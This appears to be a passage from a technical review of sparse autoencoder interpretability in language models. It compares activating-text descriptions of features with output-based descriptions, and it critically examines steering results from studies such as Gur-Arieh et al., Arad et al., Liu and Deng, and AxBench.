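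Reading a direction also doesn't require a corpus. A model's training data is often not public, and the choice of a substitute corpus can change the description, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found with BERT. VocabProj avoids this problem because it computes its list of tokens from the weights alone. TokenChange uses some prompts, but they don't have to activate the feature.

These methods depend on the vocabulary instead of a corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the methods can describe only features that vocabulary tokens can express, and may not work well for, say, a feature that tracks position in the text. They also found the descriptions sensitive to the prompt given to GPT-4o mini. For simplicity, they didn't distinguish between concepts that a feature promotes and concepts that it suppresses, which could mislead someone steering, who needs to know whether raising a feature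 will produce more of a concept or less.

### Reviving dead features

The two approaches differ most plainly on dead features, which have an output direction but no activating text to describe. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that up to 29% of the features in some Gemma-2 autoencoders were dead, and tested whether output descriptions could help find text that activates these features.

The researchers sampled 1,850 features of Gemma-2-2B that Neuronpedia listed as dead, from autoencoders trained on the residual stream and on MLP outputs. For each feature, a Gemini model used the output descriptions to write 150 sentences intended to activate it. The researchers also built 1,450 sequences from the tokens VocabProj and TokenChange identified, both promoted and suppressed. Some sequences contained a single token after the symbol that marks the start of a text, and others combined up to 32 random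 tokens from the list. A feature counted as revived if any of the 1,600 prompts activated it.

The prompts revived 491 residual stream features (62%) and 85 MLP features (9.1%). These percentages correspond to a total of about 1,730 features, slightly fewer than the stated sample. Of the 576 revived features, 423 (73%) activated on just the start symbol and one token. The sentences written by Gemini accounted for 70 (12%).

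One feature in layer 23 shows the method at its best. Activating text had revealed nothing about the feature, but VocabProj described it as being about gaming, players and game mechanics. That description predicted both an input and an effect. A line about player agency and branching narratives activated the feature, and when the researchers amplified it and let the model continue from "I think", the model wrote about the best way to introduce a game.

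The success of single tokens suggests that in many of the other cases, the feature looked dead because Neuronpedia's sample lacked the token it responds to. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and the sample contained about 3.2 million tokens of text, so many rare tokens probably never appeared in it. The residual stream still carries the embedding of the current token, so a feature there may well have an output direction close to the input it detects. MLP outputs contain less of the current token, which might explain why promoted tokens revived so few MLP features.

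The test has two weaknesses as evidence for output descriptions. It has no control group of prompts made from other features' tokens, so it is unclear how many features would have activated on some of 1,600 arbitrary prompts. A single token after the start symbol is also unusual input, and a feature could respond to it for reasons unrelated to the token's meaning. Still, the high success rate for residual stream features shows at least that features labeled "dead" are often just inactive on the sample used to check them.

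This result is also in some tension with the main argument for the approach. If a feature matters because of what it changes, a feature that stays inactive on millions of tokens matters very little to the model's ordinary behaviour. Describing dead features is mainly useful to people who worry about rare inputs, such as a dangerous topic that a general corpus hardly covers.

### How many features promote a coherent set of tokens

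An output description is useful only if the tokens a feature promotes have something in common. Liu and Deng tried to count the features that meet this condition, using only the weights. They applied the logit lens to each output direction and computed three scores from the result. They chose these scores from 23 candidates because the three overlapped only moderately with each other.

Levenshtein similarity measures how alike the top ten tokens are in spelling. For two tokens, it is 1 − d/n, where d is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one into the other and n is the length of the longer token. "Pull" and "pulled" differ by two edits and the longer has six letters, so they score 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. "Red" and "blue" score 0. A feature's score is the average over all 45 pairs. Cosine similarity is averaged over the same pairs but compares the tokens' embedding vectors, so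 it can be high for related words that are spelt differently.

The last score is the entropy of the top 100 tokens, which measures how concentrated the feature's influence is. A softmax over their logits gives probabilities pᵢ, and the entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. It is close to 0 if one token has nearly all the probability, and ln 100 ≈ 4.6 if all 100 are equally probable.

Liu and Deng flag a feature as semantic if it meets the threshold on all three scores. The score distributions had no natural gap where they could set the thresholds, so Liu and Deng used the median scores from one layer about two thirds of the way through each model. They then checked hundreds of features from other layers by hand.

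| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum Levenshtein similarity | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Minimum cosine similarity | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.61 | 0.55 | 2.91 |
| Features passing all three, average over layers | 24.0% | 25.6% | 23.3% |

About a quarter of the features in each model pass all three tests, but this figure depends partly on the thresholds. In the layer used to set them, half of the features pass each test by definition. An eighth of that layer's features would pass all three if the scores were unrelated, and half would if the scores were identical. Liu and Deng report correlations between 0.53 and 0.69 for Gemma-2-9B. If the scores followed a joint normal distribution with those correlations, between 26% and 31% of the layer's features would pass, regardless of how coherent their tokens were.

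Passing also means different things in different models, because their thresholds differ. Gemma's entropy threshold of 0.55 corresponds to an even spread over fewer than two tokens, and Llama's threshold of 2.91 to an even spread over about 18. A Llama feature can therefore pass with a far more diffuse effect than a Gemma feature, so the similar pass rates don't show that the models have similar shares of coherent features. Comparisons between layers of one model are more informative because the thresholds stay the same. Liu and Deng found that the pass rate varied greatly with depth, and that the pattern of variation stayed the same under reasonable changes to the cutoff.

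To check the scores against something closer to human judgement, Liu and Deng showed a language model the top five tokens of a feature and asked whether they expressed one coherent meaning. The model's answers agreed with the scores at κ = 0.83, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the test used equal numbers of coherent and incoherent features, the two agreed on just over 91% of them. However, the test included only features that had passed all three of the scoring tests or failed all three. The model and the scores would be most likely to disagree on features that pass one or two, which may be close to half of the total.

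The judge's instructions also defined coherence more broadly than the scores do, counting a close family of words, for example a list of colours, as one meaning. Such a list could fail the scoring on spelling alone. Some features that Liu and Deng don't flag may therefore promote understandable sets of words, and an explainer model that reads each feature's list, as in VocabProj, could describe them well.

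A coherent list of tokens still doesn't show that a feature changes predictions on real text. Liu and Deng therefore also ablated flagged features, cutting each text off at the token where the feature was active and comparing the effect on the logits with that of ablating matched features. They needed the comparison because removing almost any vector from the stream changes the logits a little. They ran a similar test on features flagged for their role in attention, matching each with an unflagged feature active at the same token, with an output direction of nearly the same length. In that test, the flagged feature had the larger effect in at least 88% of pairs at every layer they tested.

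These ablations can test only claims about a feature's output direction, not claims about what activates it. Liu and Deng note this limit in their own analysis of encoder directions, where they rely on the judge model instead. They also suggest that many of the features without a coherent list of promoted tokens serve other purposes in the model, such as directing attention, which such a list would not reveal.

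## The case that it depends on the feature and its layer

A third view is that no single kind of description suits every feature. Activating text best describes features that mainly detect patterns in the input, while the output direction better describes features that mainly raise the probability of particular tokens. Some features need both descriptions. Paulo and colleagues had already singled out features whose effect on the output is easy to explain. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) turned the idea into two measurements and called the two kinds of feature input features and output features.

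Every feature activates on some inputs and adds a direction to the residual stream when it does, so the distinction between input and output features is about which of the two a person can easily describe.

### The input score and the output score

Both scores start from the same list of tokens, which Arad and colleagues call ℓ. They apply the logit lens to a feature's output direction and keep the 20 tokens the direction promotes most.

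The input score compares ℓ with the tokens that activate the feature. For each feature, the researchers take between 20 and 100 strongly activating passages from Neuronpedia and find the token with the highest activation in each. These tokens form T (with repeats counted, judging by the scores they print). The score is the share of T that also appears in ℓ:

S_in = |{t ∈ T : t ∈ ℓ}| / |T|

Suppose a feature's activation peaks on "engine" or "engines" in 40 of 50 passages and on unrelated words in the other ten. S_in is 40/50 = 0.8 if the feature's output direction promotes both of those tokens, but 0 if it promotes "fuel" and "diesel" instead, even though the feature activates on the same text in both cases.

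The output score comes from steering. The researchers run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and record its predictions for the next token. They then raise the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature on that prompt, and run the model again. In each run they find the token from ℓ that the model ranks highest, with rank r and probability p, and compute

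P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the difference between the two runs:

S_out = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

The rank factor hardly affects the score in practice. At most 100 of Gemma 2's roughly 256,000 tokens can each have a probability of 1% or more, so the factor for any such token is above 0.999. The listed tokens are usually improbable after a neutral prompt, so the output score is roughly the highest probability any of them reaches after steering. A feature that strongly promotes tokens outside ℓ would therefore score close to zero. Arad and colleagues designed the score to select features for steering, and report that using it improves steering results two- to threefold.

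### "Primary" and "hair"

Their example of an input feature is feature 9508 in layer 8. Its output direction promotes spellings of "primary", such as "PRIMARY" and "Primary", and the feature also activates strongly on these tokens. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. The researchers steered with the feature on a prompt that began "She saw a". At low strength, the model continued with a woman in the distance. At medium strength, it wrote about a teacher, and at high strength, it kept repeating "school", with an occasional "primary" or "education".

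Arad and colleagues count this as a failure to steer, and note that the model wrote as if the previous word had been "primary". But this is also an effect on the output, because later layers received the direction for "primary" and predicted what usually follows the word. Even the teacher at medium strength, which they mark as no effect, could be an early sign of this. The near-zero output score means only that the feature doesn't make the model say "primary". Its total effect is largely on "school", which is apparently not in ℓ, so neither score measures it. TokenChange, which finds the tokens that change most, might well describe the same feature as about schools.

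Arad and colleagues use feature 8827 in layer 22 as their example of an output feature. Its output direction promotes "hair", "hairs" and similar tokens, and its output score is 0.81. At a suitable steering strength, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd, "her hair a mess", and at a higher strength it repeated "hair". The feature's input score is 0, so its activation didn't peak on one of the promoted tokens in any of the sampled passages. It could still have a recognisable input, perhaps words that tend to come before "hair", such as "blonde" or "curly", but they don't print its activating text.

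### How the scores change with depth

The researchers computed both scores for 100 random features in each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, for totals of 2,600 and 4,200 features. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Both scores were low in the layers in between, roughly 13 to 17 in the smaller model and 21 to 27 in the larger one.

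A layer's typical score doesn't determine what each feature in it does. A feature for "contact" in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B has an input score of 0.87, though most features at that depth score near zero. Selecting features by output score improved steering even when the researchers considered only late layers, which would not happen if depth alone determined a feature's role.

Middle-layer features may still play a role despite their low scores. Both scores depend on a list of vocabulary tokens, and a feature may respond to something, or cause something, that no token names. Liu and Deng found, for example, that middle-layer features participate the most in attention.

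Early features can affect predictions even when their output scores are near zero. In the ablation test by Liu and Deng, removing a feature with coherent promoted tokens from layer 5 of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, changed the logit of its most promoted token by a median of 1.4, compared with 0.04 for matched features. This is compatible with near-zero output scores because a change of 1.4 in a logit only multiplies a token's odds by about four. If the token had one chance in a million, the model would still almost never produce it. The median change stayed between 0.8 and 1.4 up to layer 25, then rose to 2.1 in layer 30 and 7.1 in layer 40. On both measures, features near the end of the model have the strongest effect on the tokens they promote.

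In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated features that activate on a single word and its variants, at every layer of several models. The model's logit for the word fell significantly in 178 of 208 combinations of model, autoencoder and layer. Ablating features in early layers disrupted the layers that followed, while ablating them in late layers changed the output directly. An early feature that detects a word can therefore matter a good deal to the prediction, but its effect depends on later layers.

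### One token matrix or two

In both Gemma 2 models, the share of features that pass Liu and Deng's coherence tests is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. Many early features therefore promote coherent tokens, which at first seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues' finding that steering with early features seldom makes the model produce those tokens.

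The likely explanation is that Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Suppose an early feature detects "primary" and has an output direction similar to its encoder direction. Both directions lie close to the embedding of "primary". The unembedding contains the same vector, so the logit lens returns "primary" as the promoted token. The list of promoted tokens is coherent, but it reflects what the feature detects. The left side of the U would then consist mostly of input features and the right side mostly of output features, which agrees with the two scores.

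In Llama-3.1-8B, which has two separate matrices, the two groups come apart. Besides the promoted tokens, Liu and Deng tested a second list for each feature i, which they computed as

l_E = W_enc⁽ⁱ⁾ W_Eᵀ

This multiplies the encoder direction by the embedding W_E, to find tokens that should activate the feature.

In Llama, almost no features pass the logit lens test in the first layers, but the share that pass climbs steadily to more than 50% in the last layer. When the test uses the encoder direction and the embedding instead, the share starts very high and becomes negligible after the first third of the model. The two curves cross at layer 11 of 32, where fewer than 1% of features pass either test. In Gemma 2, both methods give nearly the same U-shaped curve. The layers where tokens describe neither a feature's input nor its output also come earlier in Llama, at about a third of the depth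 rather than just past half as in Gemma 2, so "middle layers" only loosely describes where such features are.

The thresholds for the encoder side, again the medians of one layer, are very lenient in absolute terms. A Llama feature can pass with an average cosine of 0.03 between its tokens' embeddings, and the entropy cutoff of 4.60 is almost the maximum possible for 100 tokens. Even so, the judge model found a coherent meaning in 80% of the Llama features that passed all three tests on the encoder side, and in only 0.5% of those that failed all three.

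Liu and Deng attribute the contrast between the models to their embeddings. This is convincing for early layers, since in Llama a direction close to a token's embedding need not be close to the same token's unembedding. But they also used different autoencoders, Gemma Scope for Gemma and Llama Scope for Llama, and Cho and colleagues found that this choice matters. In comparisons on the same base model, Gemma Scope features for single words were often hard to replace. After a Llama Scope feature was ablated, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96–98% of the time. Changing only the activation function reversed the sign of the difference, so Cho and colleagues suspect the training recipe. Some of the contrast between Gemma and Llama could therefore come from the autoencoders. Training one kind of autoencoder on several models, some with shared embedding and unembedding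 matrices and some without, would help separate the two causes.

### Reading a token without writing it

The input score depends on whether a feature's activating tokens are among the tokens it promotes. A feature that activates only on "New" and promotes only "York" and other place names would therefore have an input score of 0, as would a feature whose activating tokens have nothing in common. A high input score is good evidence that a feature responds to particular tokens, but a low score could mean either that it doesn't or that it promotes different tokens.

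The input score would probably work worst in the early layers of Llama. Liu and Deng found many features there that respond to a coherent set of tokens, but almost none that promote one. If the logit lens returns an incoherent list, the activating tokens are unlikely to be on it, so the input score would be close to zero even though these features are the most closely tied to the current token. Arad and colleagues tested only Gemma 2, whose shared matrix hides much of this problem, and they say their method needs testing on other models and autoencoders.

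Multiplying the encoder direction by the embedding avoids the problem because it doesn't use the output direction. In the three-token example from the first section, this method would return "New" even if the output direction pointed entirely at "York", or at nothing recognisable.

This comparison is reliable only while the residual stream still resembles the embedding of the current token. A feature that detects errors in code uses information computed by earlier layers, which no token's embedding represents. The comparison can also mislead in a model that uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Late in Gemma 2, the stream increasingly represents the next token, so an encoder direction that matches the embedding of "hair" may be detecting that the model is about to write "hair". The listed tokens would then appear to describe the feature's input when they actually describe the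 model's prediction. The judge model can't catch this error because it only checks whether the tokens belong together.

Cho and colleagues checked this by running the model on 4,096 sequences of text. They examined 2,872 Llama Scope features whose output directions closely matched the embedding of a single token, and every feature activated on its matching token at least once. A single activation is a lenient test, but the result suggests that the input embedding can help identify which tokens activate a feature, even in a model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices.

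### When one description isn't enough

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions by hand for a random sample of 100 Gemma 2 features, half from the residual stream and half from MLP outputs. Each feature had one description from its activating text and one from VocabProj, the method that reads the tokens its output direction favours. The researchers sorted the pairs into four groups:

| Relation | Share | How the descriptions compare |
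|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | The activating and promoted tokens match |
| Composition | 23% | They cover different aspects that make sense together |
| Abstraction | 23% | The promoted tokens express a broader concept |
| Different | 13% | They have no clear relation |

In one case of composition, the feature activates on mentions of political events and milestones, and promotes words for days, weeks and months. In a pair with no clear relation, the feature activates on mentions of notable places and organisations, but promotes tokens that suggest self-reflection and purpose.

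For about two features in five, then, either description would be enough. The figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points because the sample is small. The selection was also favourable, since the researchers considered only descriptions that had passed both the input and output tests. This excluded features that one of the methods couldn't describe, for which the two descriptions would presumably agree less often. Choosing between "composition" and "different" is also a matter of judgement, because it depends on whether the reader can think of a link.

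Another of their examples shows best why a feature might need both an input and an output description. It activates mainly on text about competition in business and finance, and it promotes "war". A reader would probably expect it to produce more business writing if given only the input description, and battles if given only the output description. Together, the descriptions suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". The input and output scores alone could not show this. If steering made "war" probable enough, the feature would count as an output feature, but that label leaves out the context in which it normally promotes the word.

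A few features do score high on both measures, and Arad and colleagues call these hybrid features. The layer 18 feature for "contact" is one. The first tokens on its list are forms of "contact", but "lenses" comes further down, and steering made the model repeat "lenses". Similarly, a feature for "long" produced "term", and one for "enter" produced "into". To check that this was more than a handful of cases, the researchers used pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two tokens occur together than they would by chance:

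PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Features with an input score of at least 0.1 tended to generate tokens with a significantly higher PMI with the top token on their list, regardless of their output score. The data covered only 100 to 200 token pairs per model, but they suggest that hybrid features are much like the "New" and "York" feature, in that their output direction mixes the word they activate on with a word that often follows it. A description based only on the top few promoted tokens would miss the word that follows.

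Hybrids may also be rare because a word seldom occurs twice in a row, so a feature that has just detected "primary" would seldom improve the model's predictions by making it say "primary" next. Most features would then score high on at most one measure, even if they all had both a clear input and a clear effect.

### From word features to "say X" features

Researchers at Anthropic label features by either input or output when they trace how a model produces an answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) drew attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and help reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. Although these are not sparse autoencoders, each feature also has an encoder direction and separate output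 directions.

In one example, an 18-layer model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph starts with features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". These activate features for saying each word's first letter in the right position, which in turn activate a "say DAG" feature that raises the logit of "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues use "say X" for any output feature that promotes a particular token X. Features at the start of this path are labeled by the input that activates them, while those at the end are labeled by the output they promote.

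An attribution graph also offers another way to describe the features in between. The influence of an earlier feature s on a later feature t is

A = a_s · w

where a_s is the activation of s, and w measures how strongly its output directions align with the encoder direction of t, added up over the paths between them. The graph can therefore express a feature's effect as a list of later features that it activates, even if its output directions favour no recognisable tokens. That could suit many of the middle-layer features that score low on both of the measures by Arad and colleagues.

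Such a description holds for only one prompt, however, because both the activation and the paths through attention depend on the text. Ameisen and colleagues also keep the attention patterns fixed when they compute w, so the graph omits any influence a feature has by changing where the model attends. In the acronym example, the graph shows the word "National" barely affecting the output, and they suspect it matters mainly through attention. A middle-layer feature that mainly affects where the model attends would remain just as hard to describe.

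## Whether input descriptions predict effects on the output

An input description is a claim about when a feature is active, but people often use it to predict what the feature does. Someone who wants a model to write about weddings may search for a feature labeled "weddings" and raise its activation. This works only if the text that activates the feature also indicates its effect. This approach worked for Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature, but it probably wouldn't work for the genetics feature that promotes "among". Researchers have since tested the link on thousands of features, and their results depend a good deal on how they chose the features and what they counted as an effect.

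### Early warnings

The first doubts were about neurons. Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons against both activations and interventions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarize the result as showing that the neurons lacked causal influence on the concepts named in the explanations. This is only weak evidence that activating text is a poor guide to effects, because many of the explanations were also wrong about when the neurons activated, and accurate ones might have predicted the effects better.

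Paulo and colleagues found a clearer case in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. One feature there makes the model output words associated with reputation, an effect that is easy to describe. But the feature has no simple description in terms of its inputs, and its detection score is only 0.6. It is active where words about reputation are likely to come next. A good input description would have to cover everything that makes the model predict such words, which means describing much of the computation in earlier layers.

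They introduced intervention scoring to measure how easy such effects are to describe. The original model writes some text normally and some with the feature's activation changed. A scoring model then estimates how probable a description z is after reading each text:

S = average of [log p(z | text with the intervention) − log p(z | text without it)]

Suppose z is "words about reputation", and the scoring model gives it a log probability of −20 after normal text and −14 after the altered text. The score is the difference, 6. If the altered text contained nothing related to reputation, the score would be close to 0.

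A strong enough intervention would make almost any feature score well, because the model would repeat the same few words after every prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength, measured by the KL divergence, or how far the intervention moves the model's predicted probabilities from their usual values.

Gur-Arieh et al. and Arad et al. both cite a negative correlation between this score and the input-based scores, which Arad et al. call weak. Features whose inputs are easy to describe thus tend to have effects that are slightly harder to describe. This fits the view that some features mainly detect inputs and others mainly promote outputs. But the correlation doesn't show whether a feature's input description predicts its effect, because intervention scoring rates how well a description fits the effect, regardless of what activates the feature.

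### Testing each description twice

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each description against both the feature's inputs and its effect on the output. They sampled 4,160 autoencoder features from Gemma-2-2B, 2,560 from Llama-3.1-8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small, along with 2,560 MLP neurons from the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the input descriptions came from Neuronpedia.

In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro read a description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. Each sentence's score was the feature's highest activation on any of its tokens. The description passed if the first five sentences had a higher average score than the other five.

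This test is lenient because one activating token in five sentences can be enough to pass. Its chance level also differs between features and neurons. An autoencoder feature is inactive on most text, so a useless description usually produces ten zeros, which is a tie and counts as a failure. A neuron's activation is rarely exactly zero, so a useless description would pass about half the time. This may partly explain why input descriptions passed for 85.6% of the Llama neurons but only about 57% of Gemma's residual stream features.

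In the output test, the researchers gave the model three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", and let it write up to 25 tokens with the feature clamped to a high activation. They repeated this at four strengths, which they set by KL divergence as Paulo and colleagues had done. This produced 12 texts for the feature, and they used the same procedure to produce 12 for each of two random features. GPT-4o mini then read the description and chose which of the three sets matched it. Random guessing would be right one time in three.

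The results for Gemma's residual stream features were:

| Source of the description | Passed the output test | Recognised, allowing for guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 49.2% | 24% |
| Tokens the output direction promotes (VocabProj) | 56.5% | 35% |
| Tokens that change most under clamping (TokenChange) | 54.9% | 32% |

The pass rates have a margin of error of 2.2 points. The last column gives r, the estimated share of features that the judge recognises, assuming that it guesses on the rest and the pass rate is therefore r + (1 − r)/3. By this estimate, the judge recognises about one feature in four from input descriptions and about one in three from VocabProj descriptions. Input descriptions therefore predict some effects, but fewer than output descriptions do.

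These rates are hard to interpret in absolute terms. If clamping a feature hardly changes the text, no description can pass, and it is unclear how many features are like this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the output test fairly noisy. The test also compares each feature with only two random ones, so a broad description can pass. For example, "sports" would be good enough for a feature that makes the model write about tennis rackets, unless one of the other two also makes it write about sports.

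In the other models too, input descriptions did better on the input test and output descriptions on the output test, often by large margins (up to 15 to 30 points). Pass rates on the output test were lower for MLP features (45–50%) than for residual stream features (about 66%). Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers change the residual stream only gradually, which would make their features harder to steer with. VocabProj did worse in early layers than in late ones, where fewer layers remain to transform what the feature adds.

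### Combining the descriptions

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also combined the methods, either by giving GPT-4o mini the raw evidence from several methods or by placing the finished descriptions one after another. For the autoencoder features, the combinations of all three methods did better on both tests than any method alone. Asking a language model to merge the descriptions into one summary worked less well.

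Adding promoted tokens helped even on the input test. With both activating text and VocabProj tokens, 66.9% of the descriptions of Gemma's residual stream features passed, ten percentage points more than with activating text alone. In Gemma, the promoted tokens often include the activating ones, so they may have supplied activating tokens that the text examples missed. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that the descriptions may also have passed more often because they were longer, which gives Gemini more chances to write a sentence with at least one activating token. In that case, part of the gain comes from the lenient test rather than better descriptions.

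The exception was the Llama neurons, for which Choi and colleagues had selected the best of many candidate descriptions. Those descriptions passed the input test 89.8% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the best combination. A procedure that optimises descriptions to predict activations apparently does not need output evidence for that purpose.

### AxBench

The output test measures whether a judge can recognise an effect. Successful steering also requires the text to stay fluent and useful. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods in *AxBench*, a benchmark where a researcher steers the model towards a concept while it answers ordinary instructions. For autoencoders, the concept is a feature's label on Neuronpedia, and the researcher steers with that feature. Since these labels describe activating text, the benchmark partly measures how well input descriptions predict the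 effects of steering.

A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept (C), whether it is fluent (F) and whether it relates to the instruction (I). The score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/F + 1/I)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. A feature therefore scores 0 if it makes the model repeat "wedding" instead of answering, or if it leaves a good answer unchanged.

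On the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, autoencoders scored 0.191 in layer 20 and 0.140 in layer 31. Prompting the model to include the concept scored 1.075 and 1.072. Difference-in-means, which steers with the difference between average activations on two classes of text, scored 0.322 and 0.158. LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights on examples of the concept, scored 0.602 and 0.580.

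A low score doesn't identify the cause. The label may be wrong about the effect, the effect may be too weak at any strength that leaves the text fluent, or the feature may be a poor choice for the concept. Later papers have tried to separate these possibilities.

### Filtering by output score

Arad and colleagues argued that AxBench had simply steered with the wrong features. They repeated the test on its 1,000 pairs of concepts and features, then dropped features whose output score, which measures how probable steering makes a feature's promoted tokens, fell below a threshold:

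| Features used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All (AxBench's own result) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All (repeated test) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper's headline claim of a two- to threefold improvement comes from comparing its filtered scores with AxBench's own results. The strictest filter raised the paper's own unfiltered score by 86% in layer 20 but by only 21% in layer 31, so most of the apparent improvement in layer 31 existed before any filtering.

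Arad and colleagues suspect that the unfiltered scores differ because they sampled different instructions, or because ratings from a language model are unstable. They also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. The order of averaging may matter too. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that AxBench computes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages the results. Arad and colleagues average each rating over five answers and then take the harmonic mean, which never gives a lower score. Suppose one answer has ratings of 2, 2 and 0 for concept, fluency and instruction, and another has 0, 2 and 2. Both answers score 0 by AxBench's method, so their average is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 2 and 1, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2.

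The filter also drops a concept from the average if its feature fails the threshold, rather than finding a better feature for it. Arad and colleagues don't report how many concepts remain. In a separate test on random features, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of them, so a threshold of 0.1 must remove more. Layer 20 is close to the middle layers, where output scores are usually low, so its score of 0.546 may come from few concepts. The drop from 0.373 to 0.338 at a stricter threshold also suggests that the average is noisy.

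Arad and colleagues then compare the filtered scores with AxBench's results for other methods, which cover all concepts. In layer 20, they report that the filtered autoencoder reaches 90.7% of the score of the best method that steers through the model's internal representations. But the 90.7% is relative to LoRA, which they don't count among those methods. Relative to ReFT-r1, the best one they do count, the figure is 87%. In layer 31, the filtered autoencoder scored higher than ReFT-r1 (0.470 to 0.401). A fair comparison would score every method on only the concepts that pass the filter, since those may be easier for all of them.

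The result is still evidence about input descriptions, because the judge compares the steered text with the Neuronpedia label, which the filter never uses. If scores rise when the filter removes features with weak effects on their promoted tokens, the labels of the remaining features must predict steering better. So some of AxBench's failures probably came from features with little direct effect rather than from labels that named the wrong effect.

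### Interpretability and steering across autoencoders

If input descriptions predicted effects well, autoencoders with more accurate descriptions should also be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* by training 90 autoencoders across three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), five autoencoder designs and six levels of sparsity. For each autoencoder, they measured how well a language model could predict from descriptions which passages activate the features, and how well 100 of the features steered the model it was trained on, using AxBench's scoring.

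They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, corrected for ties. The overall value was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). Ignoring ties, this means that in a pair of autoencoders, the one with the better descriptions also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

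The relationship varied with sparsity. τ was 0.54 among autoencoders with about 50 active features per token and −0.22 among those with about 520, though each group had only 15 autoencoders and wide confidence intervals. The sparsest autoencoders are the closest to what most researchers would use for interpretation, so the overall figure may understate the relationship in practice.

These values compare whole autoencoders, so they don't measure whether a feature with an accurate description steers the output towards the concept described. An autoencoder could score well on both measures because half of its features have clear inputs and the other half have strong effects. The correlation across individual features could therefore be stronger or weaker than 0.298, or negative.

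Wang and colleagues also proposed a new measure for choosing features to steer with, Δ Token Confidence. In the version they recommend, it is the change in −log p, where p is the probability of the model's most likely next token. If amplifying a feature raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the change is ln 0.2 − ln 0.6 = −1.1. They look for large changes in either direction. Unlike the output score, the measure doesn't depend on which tokens become more likely, and it doesn't use the feature's description or its logit lens tokens.

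| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| High output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Large Δ Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The gains over the output score are 41%, 37% and 13%. The paper reports a larger headline gain of 52.52% because it subtracts one percentage improvement over the unselected features from another and averages the differences. The output score did better than the new measure for three of the 15 combinations of model and autoencoder design, most clearly for one design on Gemma-2-9B (0.389 to 0.143). Wang and colleagues tried several groups of features and kept the best one for each autoencoder, which could inflate the gains if they used the same ratings to choose the group and to report its score.

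With that caution, the result supports the same reading as Arad and colleagues' filter. Selecting features by how much they change the prediction, regardless of how they change it, more than doubled scores that depend on an input description. Many of these descriptions must therefore have named roughly the right effect, and the unselected features did poorly partly because their effects were weak. The scores are still low on a scale that goes up to 2.

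After selecting features this way, Wang and colleagues found that τ fell to 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that the gap between interpretability and steering widens among the most useful features. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the overall link, because the confidence intervals before and after selection overlap, and keeping the best group for each autoencoder adds noise that would weaken any correlation.

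### Better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen provide the strongest evidence for input descriptions. They suspected that Neuronpedia's labels were part of AxBench's problem, so they labeled features of Gemma-2-9B from human judgements instead. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, which users tag with topics such as "baseball" when they write them. For each feature and tag, they measured how well the share of a post's tokens that activated the feature predicted whether the post had the tag.

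They scored each match with a calibrated version of F1, a measure that combines false positives and false negatives:

F1ᶜ = 2TP / (2TP + c · FP + FN), with c = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

TP is the number of tagged posts that the feature identifies, FP is the number of untagged posts that it wrongly identifies, and FN is the number of tagged posts that it misses. π is the share of posts with the tag, and π₀ is a reference share, set to 0.001. For a tag on 100 of 10,000 posts, c is about 10, so a false positive counts ten times as much as a miss.

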